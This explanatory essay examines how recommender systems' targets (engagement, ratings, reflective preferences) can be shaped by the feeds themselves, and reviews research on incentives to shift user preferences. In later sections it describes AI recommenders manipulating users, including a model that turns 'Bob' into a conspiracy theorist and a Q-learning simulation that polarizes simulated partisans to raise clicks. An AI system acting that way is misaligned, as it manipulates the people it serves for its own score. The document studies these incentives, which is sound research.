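# Recommender systems that change what their users want: can any user preference serve as the target?

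## What recommender systems optimize and why user preferences are the proposed target

A recommender system is software that picks which items each person sees first from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Such systems order the posts on Facebook and X, the videos on YouTube and TikTok, the films on Netflix and the products on Amazon. In 1992, before any of these services existed, researchers at Xerox PARC presented Tapestry, which let people record their reactions to documents so that others could filter by them. In 1997 Paul Resnick and Hal Varian named such tools "recommender systems". According to 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (2026), that name makes the software sound like a helpful adviser and draws attention away from its power to shape what people like.

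That power complicates the obvious view that a recommender's purpose is to give people what they want, because what someone wants to watch this year may depend on what the system showed them last year. Even if recommenders didn't influence preferences, companies would still have to measure them, and the available measures give conflicting results.

### How a feed is ranked

X makes a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software first gathers candidates. In the 2025 version, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced from the finished timeline back to its sources, this meant about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts seem to fit the user's interests. Filters throw out posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen,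 or that carry a safety flag. A model then estimates, for each post that remains, how likely this user is to respond to it in each of several ways. For the 2026 version X (2026) lists fifteen responses, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post and following its author, but also muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

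score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of one kind of response and w is the weight X gives to that response. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. After a few corrections, including one that keeps a single author from filling the screen, X puts the highest-scoring posts at the top and inserts advertisements between posts.

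Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that estimating the probabilities is forecasting, while setting the weights is a judgment by the platform about how much each response is worth. In 2023 the published weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose one post has a 1% chance of a reply from some user, a 2% chance of a repost and a 30% chance of a like. It scores 0.305. A more quarrelsome post, with chances of 3%, 1% and 5%, scores 0.44 and ranks above it. In August 2026 X published new weights and cut the one for replies to 5. With the other two weights unchanged, the first post scores 0.22 and the second 0.185, so their order reverses even though the user and the forecasts are the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust such weights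 often.

A ranking system's *target* is the quantity that the company builds it to raise. X's target is a weighted sum of predicted *engagement*, meaning observable use of a service, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time, and return visits.

The system uses what the user does next in two ways. First, it adds the behavior to the user's history, from which the model makes its next predictions. X, for example, has removed nearly all its hand-written rules about relevance, and its model infers relevance from what a user has liked, shared and replied to. Second, engineers retrain models on the behavior of all users. Both kinds of data contain responses only to posts that somebody saw, and earlier versions of the ranking largely determined which posts those were.

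### One viewer, three preferences

Suppose a woman watches celebrity gossip clips most nights, usually to the end. When a survey question appears under one clip, she gives it three out of five. That weekend a friend asks how she spends her evenings, and after some thought she says she would rather see fewer of those clips.

Her nightly watching expresses a *revealed preference*, one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. Her rating of three out of five is a *stated preference*, one that a person reports when asked. What she told her friend is a *reflective preference*, which is what a person judges that they want after thinking it over.

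She put the last two into words, but they differ in how much thought went into them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, insist on this distinction because people often cannot produce a reflective preference on demand. They form one as they consider their goals and how they want to spend their time on a feed. A quick rating between two videos involves little of that thought.

A reflective preference is also more modest than the *idealized* preference that some philosophers and economists discuss, which is what a person would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Nobody can observe an idealized preference, and Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing those conditions already favors one view of what people truly want, since some people feel that their truest wants emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones.

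The gossip viewer's feed depends on which measure the system uses. If it ranks by what she watches, gossip goes at the top. If it used her ratings, gossip would be somewhere in the middle, and if it followed her considered view, it would show her less gossip.

### The case against engagement

Companies rely on behavior because it is plentiful and users supply it without effort, while people who answer questions may not be fully truthful or may be swayed by the wording. Franklin and colleagues add that the industry had largely given up on ratings because they were worse than past behavior at predicting what users would do. That last reason is weaker than it sounds, because judging measures by how well they predict behavior gives past behavior a large advantage.

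Critics of engagement ranking reply that behavior alone doesn't show what people want. Someone may finish a video out of enjoyment or fear, or to check whether it is true, and Trattner (2026) observes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these motives. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author proved in 2018 that nobody can recover both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from observed behavior without making normative assumptions. The gossip viewer's record fits a woman who loves gossip and acts on it sensibly as well as it fits one who would rather be asleep and is bad at stopping, and more nights of data will not show which she is.

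There is evidence that engagement-based ranking favors posts that conflict with what people say they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored how well each user's For You feed and feed of followed accounts matched those values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in For You than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the ranking treats even an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more posts like it.

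The study does not quite show that these users got posts they did not want. Someone who values tolerance may want to read intolerant posts to argue with them, and a questionnaire about values would not detect that. Epstein also warns that the team's remedy, a browser extension that reorders feeds by stated values, could produce feeds that merely echo a person's tastes. Still, a company could correct random errors in engagement data by collecting more of it, but that would not correct a bias toward provocative posts. Such a bias is a reason to look for a different measure, and the critics propose using what people say they want, or what they say after some thought.

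### Surveys and instructions in current feeds

Some platforms already use such answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes how the company does this on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Any given viewer rates very few videos, so Meta trains a small model to predict the answers from the main ranking model's predictions about behavior. Meta includes the predicted answers in the final ranking formula alongside the engagement terms, giving a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and pushing down those with a low one.

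The new model is right 63.2% of the time when it flags a video as matching a user's true interests, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules of thumb. In a trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%.

This changes the target, but less than ranking directly by what people say would. On most nights, the system estimates the answer the gossip viewer would have given if asked, largely from forecasts of her behavior. Meta also collapses the five possible answers into two before training, so a three is no longer recorded as a middling answer. Total engagement in the trial rose by 5.2%, and retention (the rate at which users come back) rose too, so the trial contains no example of the hard case, in which people rate a feed more highly but use it less.

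A second study from Meta shows how close a survey can come to measuring engagement. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three questions in a video feed across 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One asked about interests, one asked "Was this video worth your time?", and one asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like this. They favor the last because it best predicts whether the viewer comes back the next day. But the gossip viewer could truthfully answer "very likely" about a clip she wishes she had skipped, because the question asks her to predict her own engagement, and an accurate prediction need not express a wish.

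Instructions are closer to what she told her friend. On October 13, 2026, Facebook began letting users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when the two conflict. For example, the gossip viewer may ask for less gossip and then, an hour later, watch the next gossip clip to the end.

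Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people about their preferences while they scroll. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to record a preference for avoiding them. It then steers the feed by sending YouTube simulated engagement and by inserting and removing videos directly. In a ten-day study with 15 people, the researchers compared Compass with a version that left every adjustment to the user. Videos that participants wanted to see made up 49.3% of the Compass feeds and 20.3% of the others. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times in the comparison group, which suggests that people rarely do this unprompted. However, such a small, short study is weak evidence about lasting wants. Compass also suggests preferences to its users, so it may have shaped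 some of the preferences used to evaluate its feeds.

### Ranking for tonight and ranking for the year

A company has to choose both a target and the period over which to optimize it. *Myopic ranking* optimizes only the response to the next recommendation. If a gossip clip has the best score tonight, it goes first, regardless of its effect on next month's viewing. *Long-horizon ranking* optimizes the sum of responses over many recommendations, often giving later ones slightly less weight. It can put a video with a lower immediate score first if that video raises the total.

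The usual way to optimize over a long horizon is reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, records the rewards that follow, including delayed ones, and adjusts how it chooses actions to favor those that have led to larger total rewards. The designer specifies the reward but not the strategy, which the system learns in training.

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), three researchers at Google, argued that most important recommenders were myopic and so gave up much of the long-term value they could create for users. Bakhshi and colleagues have since pointed to large-scale deployments of systems that optimize for retention. Their own survey question falls between these approaches, since it includes a guess about the future in the score of a single video.

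Optimizing over a longer period could benefit the gossip viewer. The system might recommend a documentary series that she watches less eagerly at first and is glad of by spring. But the same objective rewards anything that raises the total, and the system can raise next month's total by changing what she will want then.

### What the feed contributes to each preference

Boutilier and colleagues start from an idealized recommender. One of their simplifying assumptions, which they acknowledge fails in practice, is that users' preferences over items do not change. Under that assumption, choosing between clicks, ratings and considered judgments is a measurement problem, because the preferences already exist and the task is to find which signal measures them best. Without it the problem is harder because, as Franklin and colleagues stress, preference and behavior cause each other, so people also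 come to like what they have been doing.

The gossip viewer's habit may have grown because the feed kept showing her gossip at eleven at night. Her rating of three out of five may reflect a comparison with the other videos the feed has shown her, and she might have given the same clip a two or a four if she had seen different ones. She may want fewer gossip videos because a year of them wore her out, or because the feed also showed her a run of videos about wasted evenings. If so, the feed has partly shaped all three of the preferences that might be used to judge it.

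## What counts as a change in preference

A change in what someone watches is not enough to show that a feed changed what they want. Suppose a man joins a video app and watches ten cooking videos in his first week and thirty in his fifth. He may have come to like cooking videos more, but there are at least six other possible explanations, and a company that counts views will record the same threefold increase in every case.

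### A definition

Franklin and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish a preference, which is a comparison between things, from a desire, which concerns a single thing. A user who wants to watch both cooking videos and football clips prefers whichever he wants more. His preference can change because football has lost its appeal, even if he likes cooking as much as before.

A *preference shift* is a change in how a person ranks the same items that does not come from new information about them or a passing mood. Write R₁(b, s) for the ranking the man would give in week one if he held beliefs b about the videos and were in temporary state s, which covers such things as tiredness and what he has just been watching. Write R₅(b, s) for the same thing in week five. His preferences have shifted if

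R₁(b, s) ≠ R₅(b, s)

with the same b and the same s on both sides. In practice an observer compares the man as he was in week one with the man as he is in week five, when his beliefs and his state may both be different.

An *induced preference shift* is one that would not have happened, or would have happened differently, without the recommender. If the man's tastes shifted because he moved into a flat with a decent kitchen, the app did not induce the shift.

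### Six other explanations

He may have *new beliefs*. Perhaps he tried a recipe, it worked, and he now thinks the videos will help him save money on takeaways, which he always wanted to do. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn calls a change that comes from beliefs extrinsic rather than intrinsic. If the man learned that home cooking saved him nothing and went back to ten videos a week, that would favor the extrinsic explanation.

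He may have made a *discovery*, having liked cooking videos all along without knowing it. To check, someone could ask him before each video how much he expects to enjoy it, and afterwards how much he did. If he is discovering an old taste, he will enjoy the early videos more than he expected, and his expectations will then rise while his enjoyment stays level. If his taste is changing, the enjoyment itself will rise.

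*Habit* is a third possibility. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, treat habit as a way to save the time and effort of making decisions. In their example, a shopper finds a good price and then returns to the same seller for a while without checking others. Checking less often makes sense when it takes a lot of effort relative to the size of the purchase and when prices change slowly. The man may also have picked a cooking channel once and opened it every evening since. If a redesign of the app moved the channel, so that he had to choose again, and he chose football, habit would be the better explanation.

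*Satiation* normally makes people watch less of something, so here the viewer would have to be sated with something else. Perhaps he watched football every night for a month and is sick of it. Stigler and Becker quote the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote that the rule that each extra helping gives less pleasure assumes the person's tastes have had no time to change. A sated viewer still has his old tastes, and after a few weeks without football he should want it again.

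The *menu*, meaning which videos the feed offers and in what order, can also change what a user watches. If the feed offered him 50 cooking videos in week one and 150 in week five, and he watched 10 and then 30, he watched one in five both times. Boutilier and colleagues point out that people tend to choose what is near the top or already popular, and that the recommender itself may produce some of that popularity. We can check for these effects by restoring the mix and order of week one and counting again how many cooking videos he watches.

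The last explanation is a changed *mix of users*. This could happen with a single account only if someone else, such as a flatmate, started using it, but with averages it is easy to mistake a changed mix for a changed preference. Suppose an app has 90 users, and 10 of them watch 36 cooking videos a week while the other 80 watch none. The average is 4. If 60 of the people who never watch cooking videos leave the app, the average rises to 12, although nobody's preferences have changed. Following the same people over time would show that the mix had changed instead.

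In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish two kinds of change, using terms from machine learning. *Covariate shift* is a change in who the users are, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. *Concept shift* is a change in how given users respond to given items. Concept shift includes more than changes in preference. In their example, people find a fake news story more believable after seeing it, which is a change in belief.

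Suppose the man ranks a certain football clip above a certain cooking clip in week one, then reverses the ranking in week five, when he is equally rested, is asked the same question, and knows nothing new about either clip. This would favor a real preference shift because none of the six explanations easily accounts for it, although discovery remains possible if he had seen few cooking videos before the first ranking. The explanations can also combine. For example, a feed that offers more cooking may lead him to discover a taste he already had and then to form a habit.

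### Discovering a taste through a feed

Discovery is the hardest of the six to tell from a preference shift, because in both cases the person sincerely reports a new ranking. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model how it works when somebody else chooses what a person gets to try. Their consumer has fixed tastes but does not know them. She has an estimate of how much she values each good, or each feature of a good, and she learns from experience:

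new estimate = old estimate + weight × surprise

The surprise is the enjoyment she gets minus the enjoyment she expected. The weight can differ for each good and depends on which goods she has had together before. If she has mostly had two goods together, she cannot easily tell which one caused a pleasant surprise.

Suppose, using values from one of their simulations, that each video mixes cooking and comedy. Both are truly worth 1 to the viewer, but he thinks cooking is worth 0.9 and comedy 1.2. The feed gives him videos that are two-thirds cooking and one-third comedy. He expects ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 1.2 = 1, and he gets 1. His two mistakes cancel, so nothing surprises him, and after a hundred such videos he still believes he likes comedy better. A video of pure cooking would give him 1 when he expected 0.9, and he would begin to correct himself.

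Correlated exposure can also make fixed tastes look unstable. In another of their examples, a person has watched one video each on cooking, comedy, travel and history. He has also watched one combining cooking with comedy, one combining comedy with travel, and one combining travel with history. He then watches another pure cooking video and enjoys it one unit more than he expected. By the formula, his estimate for cooking rises by 0.38, comedy falls by 0.15, travel rises by 0.06 and history falls by 0.03. Because cooking now seems better than he thought, he gives it more of the credit for the video that combined it with comedy, and gives comedy less. The lower estimate for comedy raises the one for travel, which in turn lowers the one for history. Next week he may skip comedy, and an observer would conclude that he likes it less, even though he has watched no comedy in the meantime and his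 taste for it has not changed.

The consumer eventually learns her tastes only if her experiences keep varying in every direction, and she learns fastest when she tries one thing at a time. If two things always come together in the same proportions, she can never tell how much she likes each one. Della Lena and colleagues had this problem when they applied the model to box-office earnings. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appeared in the same films in their sample, so they could not estimate how much each actor added to earnings. They also prove that a provider who knows nothing about a consumer's tastes can best slow her learning by repeating the combinations she has already had most often. Recommenders that favor popular items do something similar, intentionally or not.

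The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it cannot show that they are. It also assumes that people update their opinions of comedy by least squares, which few people do. But Rafieian and Zuo reach a compatible result by a different method in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*. Using film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, they simulated users who always follow a recommender and users who choose for themselves. Those who followed the recommender got better films, but they learned less about their own tastes and would have chosen worse if it had disappeared. Making the recommender unavailable at random for a small part of the time restored almost all of the learning and reduced enjoyment only slightly.

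A user's stated preference may be a poor estimate of their actual taste, possibly because of the feed itself. In that case, overriding the stated preference could serve the user better than using it as the target, which could preserve the mistake.

### Could tastes be fixed?

Stigler and Becker proposed that economists should treat all tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and should explain changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes, broadly understood. Their best-known example is music. What people ultimately want, on this account, is music appreciation, which they produce for themselves:

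M = M(t, S)

M is the appreciation, t is the time spent listening and S is skill, a form of what they call consumption capital. Past listening builds up S, so each hour yields more appreciation than before. Because the same appreciation now takes less time, the listener consumes more of it, while valuing it just as before. Similarly, the cooking viewer can now follow a recipe quickly and recognize good knife work, so he gets more out of each video.

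Capital can also run down. A heroin user gets less euphoria from the same dose as use continues, and may take more while enjoying it less. Stigler and Becker suggest using price to tell the two kinds of addiction apart, since a higher price cuts consumption sharply if the addiction is beneficial and only slightly if it is harmful. On a video app, a short delay before each video might stand in for a higher price.

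They extend the argument to advertising, which they think changes people's beliefs, correctly or not, about what a product will do for them, but not their tastes. On this view, a recommender could still gain at its users' expense, but the complaint would be that it misled them or ran down their capital.

*Mises Daily* objects that Stigler and Becker eliminate changes in taste by definition, relabeling them as changes in capital. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis allows no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. That is a reasonable defense of a method in economics, but it doesn't solve the problem for recommenders, because a platform ranks videos and cannot observe appreciation. If a month of practice leads the man to rank a cooking clip above a football clip, with his beliefs and mood unchanged, his preference between the clips has changed under the definition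 above, even if some deeper taste has not. Their view does offer a fixed standard beneath these changing preferences, but nobody can measure it from clicks or ratings.

### Or made up on the spot?

Many psychologists doubt that people have a complete ranking of their options. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed more than two decades of experiments in which people ranked the same options differently depending on how the experimenter asked. In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. They chose each bet about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% put a higher price on the second, including 87% of those who had chosen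 the first.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit this finding, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The reversals seem to occur partly because naming a price draws attention to the sums of money involved. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

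Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked, instead of reading them off a "master list". If so, the ranking R depends on the method of asking as well as on beliefs and state, and a preference shift is well defined only when the method stays the same. A click and a survey answer can disagree without either being an error. The designer of a target must then decide which method should count, because there is no hidden ranking to settle the matter. Slovic and two colleagues compared people who design preference surveys to architects rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

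It is unclear how far this theory applies to a video feed. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments. Choosing what kind of feed to have fits that description better than choosing the next clip. Boutilier and colleagues add that people who appear to be constructing preferences may sometimes be learning about the items and applying preferences they already had. Della Lena and colleagues likewise show that their learners can give shifting and inconsistent evaluations even when their tastes are fixed. Learning is a plausible explanation for a new user facing millions of videos, but less so for the casino gamblers, who had the odds and payoffs of both bets in front of them.

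### What the logs leave out

A platform's logs record what it showed and what the user did next. Suppose a man finishes 20% of the cooking videos he sees in week one and 60% in week five, while the feed moves from baking to Thai street food. He might have finished 60% of the Thai videos from the start, and the system took a month to detect that preference. Or he might have finished only 20% of them in week one, and a month of cooking videos made him keener. The logs would be identical in both cases, because the cases differ in how he would have responded to Thai videos in week one, when the feed showed him none.

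The usual measures of success do not show whether a recommender has learned its users' preferences or changed them. Krueger and colleagues observe that a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. An engineer who sees accuracy rise will naturally assume that the system is getting to know its users, even if it is changing them.

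Logs are more informative when the recommender sometimes *explores*, which means showing a user unfamiliar items to learn about their tastes. If the app had shown the man a few Thai videos at random in both weeks, and he had finished far more of them in week five, better selection by the system could not explain the increase, so he would have changed in some respect. But he might have acquired a belief, a habit or a skill, discovered a taste he already had, or tired of football, and more records of what he watched would not show which. To find out, someone would have to ask him or run an experiment that changes one of these things and holds the others constant.

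## When a recommender gains by changing its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system built to maximize clicks does best by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than by showing them what they already like. Suppose the system can show a man one item each evening, and he is equally likely to click only on politics or only on sport. It will get a click on about half of the evenings. If he changes so that he always clicks on politics, it can get a click every evening. Predictability alone is not enough, since a man who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the system no clicks. But Russell thought that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he blamed such systems for a resurgence of fascism, among other things.

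*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post about this passage, grants that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is hard and that the gain might be tiny compared with matching items to their existing tastes. The post also points out that a system can make someone more predictable without necessarily changing their preferences. For example, it can introduce them to a channel whose later videos they then watch because they now know about it.

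Mathematical analysis can partly show whether a system could gain by changing its users, because that depends on the system's target. Showing that a real system has learned to do so requires empirical evidence, which is much scarcer.

### The incentive

An *incentive to shift preferences* exists when a system's recommendations can change what a user wants and when some such change would raise the system's expected score. Call a rule for choosing what to show a *policy*. The incentive exists if

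best expected score with a preference shift > best expected score without one

Whether a recommender gains by changing its users depends on its target, how users respond and how far ahead the system counts its score. It can gain this way even if nobody intends the change and the software doesn't represent preferences at all.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three easily confused claims about a system's incentive to behave in a certain way. The incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would come to exhibit the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the trained system behaves that way. For example, a news service scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict. If its learning algorithm doesn't account for how today's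 articles affect tomorrow's readership, the service will not learn to do this, so the incentive is present but hidden. A different algorithm might reveal the incentive, but the system might still not pursue it because working out which articles drive people away is too difficult.

Krueger and colleagues call the wider phenomenon *auto-induced distributional shift*, which means that an algorithm's behavior changes the data it later receives. This can be good, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions prevents some of the crashes it predicts. They also note that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve preferences could resist changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

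### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for which situation follows which action, and a single fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for one step is

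R(s, a; θ)

where s is the situation, a is the system's action and θ is the user's state of mind. The action can alter θ as well as s. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so their model covers more than preference shifts.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning typically counts each click when it happens. In effect, it scores every step by the user's state of mind at that moment:

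total = R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + …

One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare judges each moment by what the user wants at that moment. This objective can reward the system for changing what the user wants, although it seems respectful because it never lets a past or future self overrule the user's present wishes.

In their main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories at each step. By his original preferences, being left alone is worth 10 a step and seeing conspiracy theories is worth −100. Seeing them for one step turns him into a conspiracy theorist. By his new preferences, seeing more of them is worth 100 a step and being left alone is worth −100. If the system stops showing them, his original preferences return.

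If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one. Its total over n steps is −100 + 100(n − 1), compared with 10n if it leaves him alone.

| Steps counted | Always show conspiracy theories | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From the third step on, the system scores higher by turning Bob into someone he did not want to be.

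According to Carroll and colleagues, we can conclude from the numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if we can add up rewards over time and compare the old Bob's 100 with the new Bob's 100, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The dispute matters for deciding what would be good for Bob, but the incentive to change him exists either way, because a company that adds up clicks has already made the comparison. Influence may also carry a smaller penalty when the target is clicks than it does in the example. If Bob ignores an unwelcome video, the system loses only the click that another video might have received, unless he leaves the service altogether.

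The system can even gain from a change that the user opposes both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who originally values being left alone at 5 a step and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she values being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. She always prefers to be left alone, but she now scores both higher, and she returns to her old scores if the influence stops. A system that adds up her scores will therefore keep influencing her until the last step. A system that used satisfaction ratings instead of clicks could still gain by making people rate more generously.

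### How far ahead the system looks

A system's *horizon* is the number of steps over which it adds up its rewards. In Bob's case, the system gains from influence when its horizon is three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of models with finitely many situations and actions, in which the outcome of each action is certain. The user has two possible reward functions, and moves from the old one to the new one only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach. The user cannot move back to the old one.

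Let A be the average reward per step that the system can earn in the long run once the user has changed, and let B be the best long-run average it can earn if the user never changes. The theorem says that if

A − B > ε, for some ε > 0

then at any sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy changes the user. The reason is that the cost of bringing about the change is limited, while the advantage afterwards keeps accumulating. If the change costs 50 in lost rewards and then gains 2 a step, it has paid for itself after 25 steps.

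The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, although the arithmetic in his case is similar. Real tastes can also fade or return, and the effect of a recommendation is never certain. The theorem counts later rewards in full, whereas many systems discount them. If a reward at each step counts for a fraction g of one at the step before, the system gains by influencing Bob only when g is above 0.55, even over an unlimited period. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the changed user is worth more to the system. Whether that is true of anyone on a real platform is an empirical question.

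A company might conclude that it should use myopic ranking, which has a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a solid news story earns 1 from a trusting reader and a misleading headline earns 2, but a reader who has been misled stops clicking. With a horizon of one, the misleading headline wins by 2 to 1. With a horizon of ten, it earns 2 in total while honest stories earn 10, so the incentive disappears. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. (The misled reader has lost trust in the source, which is a change in belief, so this is not a preference shift in the strict sense.)

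But a longer horizon also lets the system do things that take more than one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest habit-forming sequences of videos as a possible example, so a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may give the system an incentive to encourage addiction.

Sometimes a recommender gains from influencing a user only at intermediate horizons. In one of their models, leaving the user alone earns 1 per step. Influencing the user loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third and one less in each step after that, eventually becoming negative. After five steps, influence has earned a total of 4, compared with 5 for leaving the user alone, but after six it is ahead by 10 to 6. It stays ahead through the fifteenth step, when the totals are 19 and 15, and falls behind at the sixteenth. An engineer who tested only horizons of 3 and 30 steps would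 therefore miss the strong incentive to influence this user at a horizon of 10.

It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016, YouTube ranked videos by the watch time they were likely to produce over the whole session. Each choice looked myopic because the software picked the video with the highest prediction, but the time a viewer spends in the rest of a session depends on what YouTube recommends next. Carroll and colleagues consider a company that predicts a long-term quantity of this kind, always picks the highest prediction, and then retrains the model on the results. They argue that each round of retraining improves the policy the way a standard reinforcement learning method does, so if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that is best over the long term.

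### From recommendation to preference to click

Bob's system works with rewards that depend on his state of mind, but a real recommender records only behavior. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show why such a recommender can still gain by changing its users. They imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The students' interests therefore affect what happens next, even though they are not in the records.

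What the students read can affect their interests in turn. That gives a causal path with three links:

recommendation → later preference → response to a later recommendation → reward

Recommendations also affect rewards by a shorter path, the one the designers had in mind, in which the user responds to a recommendation and the response produces a reward. A learning algorithm adjusts to the total effect of its recommendations on its rewards and doesn't distinguish between the paths. If certain early recommendations lead to more clicks a week later, the algorithm can learn to make them without estimating what the user wants.

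Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. It is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's preferences in a way that would raise its expected reward. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so user tampering covers more than induced preference shifts.

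The comparison with an imaginary world answers a good objection to Russell. In a forum discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one commenter guessed that training would select a system that shows extreme political videos even if those videos didn't make viewers more predictable, because they also get clicks in the short term. If so, a feed full of extreme videos is no evidence of user tampering. The evidence would have to be a recommendation that makes sense only because it changes the user.

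It is hard to stop a recommender from gaining by changing its users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system that ignored how users responded to earlier recommendations would have no way to learn their interests. Other researchers have proposed changing the objective so that it ignores any effect a recommendation has by changing preferences, or penalizes preference shifts that would not have happened naturally.

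### Polarizing simulated partisans

To see whether a learning algorithm would find and use this path, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. There are five users, who differ in how likely they are to click on each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
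|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender has access only to how many items from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked, not to these probabilities or the users' labels. It learns by *Q-learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation and favors the action with the highest estimate.

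Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 0.75. It does the same in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more polarized. They call the rule a great simplification.

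Suppose the factor is always 1.1. A recommender that shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing items gets an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it first shows seven right-wing items, those get only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing item to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 items, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks on average, for a total of about 18.

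The trained recommender behaved much like this. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session, apparently to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing items, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing items. It treated right-wing users the same way with the sides reversed, and it showed the centrist user mainly centrist items throughout. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in its training.

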